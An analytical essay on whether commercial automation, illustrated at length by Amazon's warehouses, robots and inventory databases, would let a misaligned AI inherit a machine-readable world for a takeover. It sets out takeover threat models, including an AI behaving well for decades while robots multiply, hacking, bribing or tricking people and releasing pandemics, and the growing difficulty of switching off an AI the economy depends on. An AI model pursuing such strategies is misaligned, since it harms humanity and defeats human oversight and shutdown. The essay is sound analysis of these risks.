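# Whether commercial automation is making the world machine-readable for a misaligned AI

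## Machine legibility, tacit knowledge and the bootstrapping problem

Machine legibility is the degree to which a part of the world exists as data that software can find, read and interpret. A parcel with a barcode is highly legible because a scanner can identify it and a database holds its destination. A tin of odd bolts under a mechanic's bench is not legible at all, even if the mechanic knows exactly what is in it. Firms have spent decades adding barcodes, sensors, maps and control software to warehouses, ports, factories and power grids, mostly because doing so is profitable.

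People disagree about whether that work also makes the world easier for a hostile AI to seize. In City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, Adam Thierer defines alignment as the process by which AI labs try to make their systems behave consistently with human goals and values. A misaligned AI is one for which this process has failed, so it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In a takeover, one or more such systems would gain lasting power over humanity against its will. Some people who doubt that a quick takeover is possible cite the large part of the world that no machine can read. Their argument borrows from older writing about states and economies.

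### The Prussian forest

The political scientist James C. Scott made legibility a central idea in the study of government with *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that premodern rulers knew very little about how many subjects they had or what those subjects owned and harvested, and often didn't know their names. Surnames, standard weights and land registers made a society easier for central government to read, and so easier to tax and conscript. The book's first example of this process is a forest.

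In the late eighteenth century the governments of Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from timber and feared that wood was running short. Their foresters had been dividing each forest into equal plots and felling one a year, which assumed that equal areas held equal amounts of wood. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot and tag every tree with a nail, using five colours for five sizes of tree. The number of nails used of each colour gave the number of trees of that size. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and drew up tables. With the tables and some field tests, a forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest.

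The tables left out whatever earned the crown no money, including the undergrowth, the birds and the insects. They also left out the ways peasants used the forest, such as feeding leaves to their cattle, making medicines from bark and roots, grazing animals under the trees and gathering firewood.

The foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows, all at once. An inexperienced crew could work it by following a few written rules. A crop might take eighty years to mature, and the first was so profitable that few people wanted the mixed forest back. The decline showed only after the second planting. *Seeing Like a State* quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had grown so well largely because it was using up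 soil that the old forest had built, and clearing away litter and dead wood had thinned that soil. Storms also flattened trees of the same age together, and spruce pests could spread easily from tree to tree.

This account is Scott's, and he chose his cases to make a point. Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, notes that Scott concedes a great deal to the planners: standard measures are useful, scientific farming multiplied harvests, and modern timber farms seem to do well. On Scott's account, disaster also requires an ideology of planning, an authoritarian government and a society too weak to resist. The details the foresters ignored eventually caused them problems, but this took about a century. Anyone who expects ignorance of local detail to stop a hostile planner needs it to work much faster.

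### Knowledge that stays with people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning, and in particular against the idea that a planning board could start from "given" data. He held that much of what keeps an economy going is knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include the shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and the employee who knows that a machine is standing idle or that there is surplus stock to draw on when a delivery fails. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those very differences. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who learns the rest of what he needs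 from prices. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why.

Hayek's shipper could at least write down which ships have room. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, was interested in knowledge that people cannot put into words when asked. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge, in the broad sense that matters for automation, is knowledge that people use in their work but cannot fully state or have never written down. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager whose client, a local business owner, wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small departures from earlier meetings, but she takes these in as a whole and could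 not list them afterwards.

### The objection to a fast takeover

Together, these ideas form an objection: an AI that seized the world's factories and power stations would not know how to keep them going, even though it would need them for at least electricity and chips. Running an economy takes local knowledge that no planner has, however clever.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots* gives the bluntest version of this argument, declaring AI domination impossible because nobody can gather the information behind countless millions of separate economic decisions. It overreaches, for example by doubting that even an omniscient AI could predict the weather two days ahead, which forecasters do routinely. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the underlying point more carefully, though it is about building useful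 AI rather than takeover. It argues that central planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, not for lack of intelligence. It accepts that AI advances rapidly without human help in chess and mathematics. In those fields the goal can be stated exactly and nothing is hidden, but neither is true in a kitchen or a shop. Thinking Machines makes tools that customers use to train their own models, so the conclusion suits its business, but the distinction is useful.

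Hayek's claim is about the best use of resources, so the objection may not apply to an AI that seizes power and tolerates a very bad use of them. His account of prices also weakens the objection, because a buyer of tin can manage without knowing anything about mines, and so could an AI with money. The AI would then depend on people willing to sell to it, who might stop once they understood what they were supplying.

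Others deny that the knowledge has to stay where it is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café, and ask who should own the cafés. Ownership matters because a manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if the partnership fails, and so has more reason to put effort into it. Two numbers drive the first result. One, λ, is the factor by which her effort pays more when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other, α, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the return on her effort that she could still earn without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

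λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from the model's rule for dividing the proceeds, which gives what a manager can earn alone three times the weight of what she and headquarters can earn as a pair. If she could keep half the return on her own, coordination would have to multiply the return by more than 2.5.

The model then adds Hayek's point about local knowledge by assuming that each café is worthless without knowledge that only its own manager can hold. Headquarters and one manager then gain nothing from having the other café as well, so the advantage of central direction no longer affects the comparison, and the managers should own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes this reason for managers to own, because it turns know-how into databases and model weights that a firm can copy and move. Their example is Walmart, whose machine learning systems at Bentonville can now use sales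 records to judge surplus stock, or one customer's taste in ice cream, better than a shopkeeper can.

The Cosmos Institute essay concedes part of this. Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, and cars now drive themselves. The essay answers that driving is mostly seeing and moving, while the bank manager is interpreting people, and that any record of her meeting reflects somebody's choice of what to write down. A file might hold the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan, but not the handshake. The point about records is solid and applies to every database. The claim that more computing power could never close the gap is less solid, because driving was once an example of the same gap.

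Walmart can read the data from its tills because it owns them. The model is about partners who agree on who should own what, and it doesn't cover how an outsider would get the data.

### The bootstrapping problem

A bolder reply is that an AI could rebuild the world so that machines can read it, rather than learn the world as it is. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this enveloping, and the foresters did it with spruce. A factory designed for robots from the start has little need of an experienced worker who knows which valve sticks.

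But the foresters already controlled the forest, since the crown owned the land, employed the guards and could punish poachers. Even so, the villagers went on grazing their animals and taking wood. An AI that did not yet control anything would face a bootstrapping problem, because it would need control of the world to make it legible and would need a legible world to gain control.

Scott's history gives it some support. His essay for Cato Unbound describes Florence's attempt in 1427 to record the names, ages, homes, land and wealth of everyone under its rule in a census. It failed, largely because people were slow to cooperate. Few Tuscans had surnames then. A third of households in the city declared a second name, a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. This pattern closely followed the strength of the Florentine state's presence, so people became readable where the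 government already had control. In other places, Scott writes, an outsider has to rely on a "local tracker", someone who knows the place and agrees to help but can also mislead.

An article in the newsletter Understanding AI rejected the takeover story and argued that the knowledge an AI would lack is held in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations. In the comments, one reader asked what would stop an AI from talking those people into helping, for some purpose that sounded harmless. The reply was that an AI might manage this, but not much faster than a human could, and that a company would tell its staff to stop answering if a stranger kept asking them oddly specific questions. Another comment pointed out how often large organisations fall for phishing. The reply also assumes that the AI is a stranger, which is doubtful if the company has already given it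 the files.

States solved the bootstrapping problem gradually, so it isn't strictly circular either. A little control let them take a rough census, which gave them a little more control. This took centuries, so the problem is mainly an objection to a fast takeover. An AI could avoid it if others had already made the world legible. The claim that commerce has done this, or is doing it, has no established name, but "the inheritance argument" fits because the AI would inherit systems that others had built for their own reasons.

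### Reading and commanding

Scott describes planned landscapes as "legible—and hence manipulable", but manipulating something also requires a means of acting on it. In his example of the modern beehive, the comb hangs in frames. A beekeeper can inspect the colony, and also enlarge the hive or take the honey, because the hive's designer made the frames removable and she has hands to lift them out.

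Operability is the degree to which software can change a part of the world by sending commands. Things are often legible to software without being operable. A networked thermometer lets a program read a room's temperature, but the program needs something like a networked thermostat to change it. Similarly, a port's software may track every container, but moving one may still require a crane driver.

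How much use a given warehouse, port or power grid would be to a misaligned AI depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Coverage: what does the system record, and what does it leave out? The foresters recorded timber and left out nearly everything else.

2. Accuracy: how often is the record right? This is separate from coverage. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, cites a 2019 Pew survey of the categories into which Facebook sorted its users for advertisers. Eleven percent of users had no category at all, a gap in coverage, while 27 percent felt that their categories misrepresented them. An AI that reads the record can add errors of its own. Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), point out that models trained to do well on average do worse in rare situations, and may give no sign that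 they are in one.

3. Operability: can software send commands back through the system, and what do those commands move?

4. Need for people: which steps still depend on somebody's judgement or physical work? A person whom an automated system needs in order to keep running is a human in the loop, whether the job is approving a payment or freeing a jammed conveyor.

5. Power to cut off: who can disconnect the system, or shut the AI out of it, and how quickly? The person with that power may be the operator on site, or a supplier or government a long way off.

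## The argument that business has already done the work

People who reject the inheritance argument often reject different parts of it, so it helps to split it into premises.

1. To act on the world at scale, an AI needs the world to be legible and operable.
2. Firms are making it legible and operable because it pays.
3. Someone other than the builder can use what the firms build.
4. A misaligned AI could get access, either because people make it the operator or because it breaks in.
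5. The part of the world that these systems cover is enough for a takeover.

The first four premises support only a weak conclusion, that an AI attempting a takeover would have less to build than in a world without barcodes and control software. This is hard to deny but not very informative, because the time saved could be an afternoon or fifty years. The strong conclusion, that the AI would have nothing to build and so would face no bootstrapping problem, also requires premise 5, where "enough" can mean two things. An AI might control enough to seize power, say through payments and communications, but not enough to keep its own chips running once the engineers stopped coming to work.

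Premise 5 could also be false today and become true later if firms keep building, so someone who rejects the strong conclusion for 2026 might accept it for 2040.

The premises come from different writers, and the philosopher who did most for premise 2 wanted nothing to do with the conclusion.

### Enveloping

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extended the word to mean adapting an environment to the limits of the machines that work in it. One of his examples is the dishwasher, which has its envelope built in. The racks hold each plate where the water will hit it, so the machine never has to recognise a plate. Factories did the same on a larger scale, arranging whole buildings around their robots. By 2011, he thought, enveloping had spread into daily life, and people had been doing it "for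 decades without fully realising it". He argued that drones and driverless vehicles were moving around more easily because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because the machines had become intelligent.

This supports premise 2 and explains how firms could produce the result without anyone intending it. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a similar system for the Soviet Union, a national computer network to allocate resources without markets. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, it would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the authorities balked at the price. Commercial automation doesn't require anyone to approve the total cost, because each firm makes a far smaller decision, as when a warehouse owner buys scanners and keeps the savings.

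Enveloping gives less support to premise 3, because each envelope is designed for a particular machine. Dishwasher racks are no use to a robot that folds laundry. An AI that took over an enveloped factory would have a place very well suited to running the machines already in it, and possibly ill suited to anything else. Shared standards are an exception, since any scanner can read a barcode.

Floridi denied that enveloping was related to a "sci-fi singularity", and he called speculation about a super AI taking over the world unrealistic. He split AI research into an engineering branch, which reproduces the results of intelligent behaviour, and a cognitive branch, which tries to produce intelligence itself. In his view, the engineering branch had succeeded and the cognitive branch had been "a dismal disappointment". His evidence was the AI of the time, when IBM's Watson had just won the quiz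 show *Jeopardy!*. AI has changed a great deal since then, so his denial now carries less weight than his description of enveloping.

He worried that people might have to adjust to surroundings built for machines, because nothing else would work. He returned to the subject in a 2013 keynote, *Enveloping the World: How Reality Is Becoming AI Friendly*, and argued that better design could reduce the burden on people. His worry bears indirectly on takeover, because removing a machine is expensive once people have arranged a workplace around it.

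### Handing over the keys

That expense is central to *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to stop developing AI before it becomes too powerful to control. The essay claims that no AI will have to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people will hand them over willingly.

The argument starts with Google, which in 2016 used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. A saving like that soon becomes the baseline, and engineers design the next system assuming the AI will be there. Competition pushes firms to rely on AI even more. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand every recommendation before acting on it, while the other just follows the AI. If the AI beats human traders, the second firm can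 make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more.

MIRI then argues that an AI able to threaten humanity would be about the most powerful system in existence, meaning it would perform best on the widest range of tasks. Because firms connect the best performer to everything they can, it would probably be running large parts of the economy before anyone had reason to fear it.

This supports premise 4 well, at least where people make the AI the operator. But trading is a favourable example, because a bad trade shows up in the accounts quickly and usually costs only money. Where one mistake can black out a city, a firm that never checks may not outlast one that does, and a regulator can make both check.

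The argument also assumes that the most capable AI will have access to business systems, which is open to doubt. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI modelled on the brain, and to appear while its developers are still testing it. In that case, the most capable AI would have no credentials for those systems and would have to hack into them.

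An intruder has a harder job than an appointed operator, who is given passwords, manuals and staff who answer questions. The intruder has to obtain all of these without being noticed, or act so quickly that being noticed doesn't matter.

The other half of the essay is about switching off an AI that the economy depends on. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary dimming of the lights for one minute. Switching off the AI would be far harder, because leaders who distrust one another would first have to agree that it was dangerous. The harm from switching it off would also grow with every improvement. Suppose a hospital saves a hundred lives a week, then installs an AI and saves two hundred.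 Removing the AI would only return the hospital to what everyone had recently accepted, but it would look like killing a hundred patients a week.

MIRI concedes that a tribute is a weaker motive than survival. A larger difficulty is that, by the essay's own account, AI is making it cheaper to switch software systems. This helps firms move to each better model, but it would also let the hospital replace a suspect model with a competitor's and still save most of the same lives. Switching would not help if the competitor's model were misaligned too, or if nobody could tell which models to suspect.

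Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the same competitive pressure, but their argument doesn't require an AI that is plotting anything. In their account, firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that delegate. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, even before it can do the work. If that is right, a hospital that wanted to go back to its old methods might find that few of its doctors still knew them.

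Their main claim is that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's labour. A ruler who depends on workers has to keep them alive, and the workers can refuse to work. A human in the loop, such as the person who frees the jammed conveyor, fills a gap in the automation but can also refuse to do the job.

### Know-how that can change hands

Premise 3 requires know-how as well as working equipment. A stolen crane is of little use to a thief if only its driver knows how to operate it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model is relevant here because it centers on whether know-how is "alienable", meaning its holder can transfer it to someone else.

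They list three ways in which AI makes knowledge easier to move. It makes written knowledge easier to reach, for example by scanning old archives. It extracts tacit knowledge from records of skilled people at work, such as transcripts, eye-tracking and data from vehicle fleets. And it finds patterns that no one knew, as in fraud detection.

Headquarters still has to think about what it receives, and people think slowly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits per second. They therefore extend the model to N managers and let headquarters process only K of their cafés at a time. As before, λ is the factor by which coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of that return she could earn alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

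λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a chain of 100 cafés whose managers could each keep half the return on their own, coordination has to multiply the return by about 7.6 if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, but by only about 1.5 if AI lets it keep track of all 100. The formula reduces to the earlier one when there are two cafés and no limit on processing.

Central direction of this kind is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. In 1991 it launched Retail Link, which generated orders for each shop and shared live data with suppliers.

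Both systems support premise 3. Walmart's suppliers could use its data even though they were outsiders. A biscuit-shop manager in the habit of following the screen would probably have followed it whoever had written the day's plan, at least until the dough looked wrong. Software can therefore operate a shop without robots if the staff follow its instructions. Some socialists have drawn a similar but hopeful conclusion, that a new government could take over corporate planning systems. But the suppliers had Walmart's permission, and every transfer in the model is part of a bargain. Knowledge that can be sold can usually be copied too. Premise 4 covers whether a hostile AI could get access to it.

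Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves give reasons why some decisions would stay local. Machine learning is weak in rare cases, though they expect this weakness to shrink. Distance delays communication even between machines, so a rover on Mars has to make some of its own decisions. The law may also still require a licensed pilot or doctor.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to their chapter, Avi Goldfarb argues that knowledge could just as well flow outwards. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already in the manual. With AI, a restaurant owner might forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this effect in their model but think the gains from coordination will usually outweigh it.

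If Goldfarb is right, premise 3 becomes stronger, because more outsiders can use what a firm knows. But the strong conclusion becomes harder to reach, because thousands of independent restaurants are harder to take over than one headquarters. Goldfarb also assumes that the AI stays under human control, so his reply is about who benefits from obedient AI.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Hayek's followers deny that anyone could gather the knowledge. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2026) quotes Thinking Machines on the failure of central planning and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. The comparison is a weak argument because AI, unlike an abacus, can be trained on Walmart's sales records.

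The Cosmos Institute essay makes a better argument, that some economic knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. It borrows an example from the economist Israel Kirzner, in which a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy for her teething child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear container, which she could have made in her kitchen for under a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't thought of using them. The essay's business example is the Walkman. Sony's surveys repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979. The demand was partly a result of the product, so a planner with every record in Japan would not have found it. The essay adds that people change their behaviour when somebody starts to plan for them, so the planner's records no longer describe the economy.

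Readers of the Cosmos Institute essay objected that it sets the bar too high. One accepted that it rules out a completely planned economy, but commented that society could still become far more centralised. Another thought that a state with better sensors and language models could plan in very important areas and do serious damage in the process.

The readers' objection is stronger still when the planner is a hostile AI. It would want electricity, chips and spare parts, and firms already have good records of who makes those. It would not need to discover the next Walkman. Kirzner's point would matter more when something went wrong, for instance if the only supplier of a part stopped making it and somebody had to notice that another part would work.

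### Whether the AI needs the build-out

Writers who take takeover seriously disagree about premises 1 and 5. Some think that an AI needs the physical build-out and will get it. *The industrial explosion*, a post about how quickly AI and robots might expand production, notes that many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Most of what the AI would inherit has then not been built yet, and MIRI's argument about competition would explain why firms will build it and hand over the controls. A misaligned AI would do best to behave well for a few decades while the robots multiplied. Byrnes describes a story like this as one standard answer to the objection that an AI would need people to run the grid and the chip factories.

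He himself thinks the AI would need very little of the build-out. He expects that almost as soon as AI can match people in general, some AI will be able to survive indefinitely without them.

A reader disputed this in the comments under his post. The reader agreed that an AI needs the build-out but doubted that it could get enough of it quickly. In the reader's view, chips and robots depend on long supply chains, and an AI that overthrew humans would also break the trade that kept it supplied. Power stations would fail within days or weeks. The reader guessed that AIs that struck before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. The reader did not rule out takeover, but thought it would take time, which people could use to monitor AIs and catch the ones that misbehaved.

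Byrnes replied that a superintelligent AI could earn or steal a lot of money within weeks, break into almost every computer, and then hire, bribe, threaten or trick people into doing what it wanted, including releasing pandemics. If the grid failed afterwards, he argued, the AI could rebuild.

To isolate the disagreement, he asked the reader to imagine that everyone on Earth dies at once. An AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann remains, running on one chip attached to a solar panel, with two robots it can steer remotely. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. Solar cells can last thirty years, and graphics chips reportedly last for decades. Students have built crude robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal, and one robot can repair another.

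Making new chips would be the hardest part, and Byrnes granted that it would take a long while. But he argued that a minimal supply chain could be far simpler than today's, which companies have designed to be cheap. A machine that draws circuits with a beam of electrons can make finer patterns than the extreme-ultraviolet machines in modern chip factories and is much easier to build, but it is extremely slow. An AI without competitors might make up for that by filling square kilometres of warehouse with such machines, which no company would do.

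The reader answered that the power would run out within two weeks. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for that reason. He admitted that many home systems shut down when the grid does, but said a resourceful electrical engineer could get round that with car batteries and wire. The reader had not realised that the AI was off the grid, and agreed that it could then rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

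The reader conceded a lot, but only about this scenario, which begins after everyone is dead, so nobody can smash the robots. The bootstrapping problem is about how an AI gains control, but here it faces no opposition from the start. The scenario also assumes that a mind as good as von Neumann's can run on one chip. Byrnes thinks human-level AI will need roughly the computing power of one gaming graphics card, but the reader expected the first such systems to need much more. A system that needed a data centre couldn't run on the scenario's rooftop solar panel.

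Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for more engineering studies that state their assumptions about AI, and names Damon Binder's work on energy as the only public example its authors could think of. Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. His work is useful for judging how fast an automated economy could grow, but it starts with far more than two robots.

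Even Byrnes's AI uses panels and graphics cards that people made and left in houses along the street. No database lists them all, so the robots have to find them by looking, and his AI can therefore survive without premise 1. Earlier, while it is still gaining power, it needs computers to break into, money to spend and people to hire, so it depends heavily on systems that others built.

The two also argued about Stalin. Byrnes said Stalin had become dictator of Russia without superhuman intelligence, and asked why an AI couldn't do the same. The reader replied that Stalin had waited a long time, already held a powerful post as General Secretary, and did not have to create a civilisation from nothing, and that other people had handled the logistics. The reader offered this as a reason to expect a slower takeover, but on this account Stalin also gained power by inheriting a working state.

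### Machines that need less preparation

Floridi's account of enveloping raises a difficulty for premise 1. If firms prepare the world because machines are bad at coping with it, then better machines need less preparation. For example, a robot that can wash dishes at an ordinary sink does not need a dishwasher.

Byrnes writes that economists expect people to develop good software for robots, while many AI researchers expect AIs to develop it. He thinks nobody will have to, because a powerful enough AI "will already be a good robotics algorithm". He compares this to a person who sits down at the controls of an unfamiliar robot and gets much better at operating it within a few hours, without anyone having to redesign their brain first.

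An AI that could read a messy workshop as well as a mechanic does would have less need of the barcodes and sensors businesses have installed, but it would be no less dangerous. The bootstrapping problem gives some protection only while the world is hard for machines to read, and such an AI could remove that protection just as barcodes and sensors can. If one existed, it would not be reassuring that firms have labelled only a small part of the world.

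The challenge is strongest for things that a machine can see and touch. An AI can't learn what is in a bank's accounts by looking around the bank, and a supplier's stock may be in a locked building two countries away. For facts like these, it still needs records or people who will tell it. It also needs a body in the right place to do physical work, such as turning a stuck valve. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay thought the most skilled manual work would resist automation for at least ten years, mainly because suitable hardware doesn't exist and would be harder to develop than the skills.

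Firms would presumably build that hardware for the same reason they bought scanners, so premise 2 would still hold. A misaligned AI would then inherit more robots and fewer prepared places. A conveyor can only move parcels along its own line, whereas a general-purpose robot could leave the warehouse and repair a generator. If such robots become common, how many there are and who can disable them will matter more than how many shelves have barcodes.

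## Amazon's warehouses

The most common kind of warehouse robot carries shelves and can only go where someone has put markers on the floor. It could not repair a generator. In mid-2025 Amazon, which calls itself the world's largest operator of mobile robots, announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots at more than 300 sites. If businesses have built something that a hostile AI could use as it is, it should be easy to find in buildings like these.

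### The route of one item

Amazon's site in Kent, near Seattle, opened in 2016 and was the first in the company's network that could handle more than a million items a day. *Behind the scenes of Amazon's automated Washington warehouse* (Stroh, 2026) follows goods through the site from arrival to departure.

When a box of toothpaste arrives at an Amazon warehouse by truck, workers unload it onto a conveyor. At a workstation, someone takes out a tube, scans its barcode and puts it into any compartment with room on a set of fabric shelves, which Amazon calls a pod. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon engineers, explains that the company mixes its stock because mixed shelves hold more and because software can get at a product quickly when copies of it are spread around the building. A single warehouse may hold more than a million different products, so the toothpaste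 might sit between a phone charger and a cookbook, and the only record of its location is in a database.

When a customer orders toothpaste, software chooses one of the tubes in stock and sends a robot for the pod that holds it. The robot drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to a picking station. It follows QR codes on the floor, according to Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter*. At the station, a projector shines a light on the right part of the pod, and a worker takes out the tube and puts it in a crate. Conveyors carry the crate to packing. There, a machine can measure a single item and cut the wrapping to fit. People pack orders of several items, and software suggests the box size. An automated system then labels the parcels, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *A visit to Amazon’s robotic fulfillment center*. Workers load them onto trailers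 bound for a sorting centre or a local delivery station.

Workers at Amazon's Kent warehouse can't memorise where the toothpaste is, as they could in an ordinary stockroom, because it is kept in many places and the shelves move. *Amazon Fulfillment Count Optimization and Defect Reduction* (2016), the Tauber Institute's summary of a University of Michigan student project at the site, reports that Kent held over 18 million units. At ten units per compartment, which is about the usual maximum, these would fill 1.8 million compartments. Without the database, a person looking for the only copy of a book would have to search 900,000 compartments on average, which would take more than seven weeks without a break at five seconds each.

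Amazon's shelves are highly legible to software but nearly illegible to people, unlike the Prussian foresters' straight rows, which were easier for people to read too. An AI that gained access to the database would not need experienced staff to tell it where items are, because the staff don't know. For the same reason, people who shut the software down could not easily run the warehouse by hand.

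### Steering the robots

A central program gives each robot its jobs. Hundreds of robots on one floor get in one another's way, so Amazon also wants to predict traffic jams. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes a set of models for this purpose. The data include each robot's position, heading and destination, and whether it is carrying anything. A robot can only drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The engineers trained the models on millions of robot-hours of this data to predict what the robots would do next, much as developers train a language model to predict the next word.

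They tried four designs and tested them on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of training. Each model had to forecast the next 60 seconds.

| Design | What the model works from | Parameters | Path error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and its nearest neighbours | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
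| Image-floor | The floor as a grid of pixels | 900 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of linked points | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Path error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths after they are lined up in time. Congestion error compares the predicted and true shares of travel time that robots lose to waiting for one another.

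The robot-centric model was the best on both measures, though it used data on only the 30 nearest robots and nearby shelves and floor markers. The comparison is rough because the models differed in size and amount of training data. The result fits Hayek's view that local circumstances matter, but they don't prevent central control here, because one model can make the local prediction for every robot at once.

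Amazon says DeepFleet will improve the robots' travel time by 10 percent, which Digital Commerce 360 (2025) calls an estimate. The DeepFleet paper can't confirm this figure, because the engineers measured how well the models predict traffic, not how much time they save. The paper describes uses such as rerouting robots around congestion as future work.

### Robots with hands

Carrying a shelf is much easier for a robot than putting something on it. Hudson and colleagues write that people put items on shelves by hand more than 14 billion times a year. In May 2025 Amazon presented Vulcan, its first robot with a sense of touch. Amazon says Vulcan can pick and stow about 75 percent of the types of item Amazon stores, and can alert a person to help with an item it can't move.

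In the stowing robot that Hudson and colleagues describe, a thin aluminium plank pushes aside whatever is already in the compartment, while a separate arm holds open the elastic bands that stop things falling out. Two paddles with built-in conveyor belts then feed in the new item, and force sensors limit how hard the robot pushes. A person does all this with a complicated set of two-handed movements. The engineers divided the job into parts that special hardware could do, so they did not need workers to put their tacit knowledge into words.

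Observers checked 100,000 of the robot's stowing attempts in a working warehouse, and 86 percent succeeded. In 9 percent the robot failed but kept hold of the item, and in the other 5 percent something else went wrong, usually an item falling on the floor. When the robot had to sweep other items aside first, its success rate dropped to 67 percent. In March 2025 it stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. At these rates, one robot would drop about ten items an hour that somebody would have to pick up.

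Fortune (2025) reported that Vulcan was already working in Spokane, Washington, and on trial in Hamburg, with further sites due in 2026. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced on 22 October 2025 that Amazon was testing Blue Jay, a set of robotic arms, in South Carolina. Blue Jay did the work of three stations and could also handle about 75 percent of item types. It had gone from concept to production in little more than a year, and Amazon expected it to become a core technology at its same-day delivery sites. On 25 February 2026, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying it no longer used Blue Jay but would keep the underlying technology. Firms automate to make money and will drop robots that don't pay, so a count of announcements will exaggerate how much machinery a misaligned AI could take over.

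Amazon's Proteus robot moves carts. The current version, used at 25 US sites, can work among people without a fence, but only in dock areas. In June 2026 Amazon showed a new version that takes instructions in ordinary language and works out the route and timing itself. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026), it will be able to work across the whole warehouse floor and should reach Europe in the first half of 2027. More people will be able to use it than a machine that needs special commands, but it might also be easier for an intruder to use, because there would be less to learn.

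Amazon may also fully automate delivery stations, the last stop before a parcel goes to the customer's door. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes the internal plan, called Project Tetromino, which Business Insider obtained. The stations might use technology from Boxbot, a start-up whose storage trays put packages in the right order for loading a van.

### What people still do

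Amazon's Kent warehouse has more than 3,000 mobile robots, according to Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon Robots Keep Getting Smarter*, and about 3,500 workers. During a tour described in Supply Chain Dive, people unloaded trucks, stowed and picked items, packed multi-item orders and took parcels to the dock. The robots that carry the pods work in a fenced area, and "amnesty floor monitors" restart them when they stop and clear obstacles from their path. Amazon calls an item that has fallen on the floor "amnesty".

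Better robots change these jobs but don't eliminate all of them. In the stowing trial, a person still checked each item for damage and took out anything unsuitable, such as liquids, before putting the rest on a conveyor. One person could feed three robots. Amazon says the advanced robotics at its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, require 30 percent more maintenance and engineering staff.

Most of these people take instructions from software. BloombergQuint reports that Amazon's algorithms assign workers tasks, set their targets and flag those who miss them. Amazon says that most processes allow a human to oversee or intervene. Managers may also start taking advice from software. Project Eluna, which Amazon announced with Blue Jay, is an AI system that uses data from the whole building to recommend actions, such as moving staff to prevent a bottleneck. Amazon planned to pilot it in Tennessee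 in late 2025. Managers could still reject its recommendations, as managers of Mrs. Fields shops could reject those of their software.

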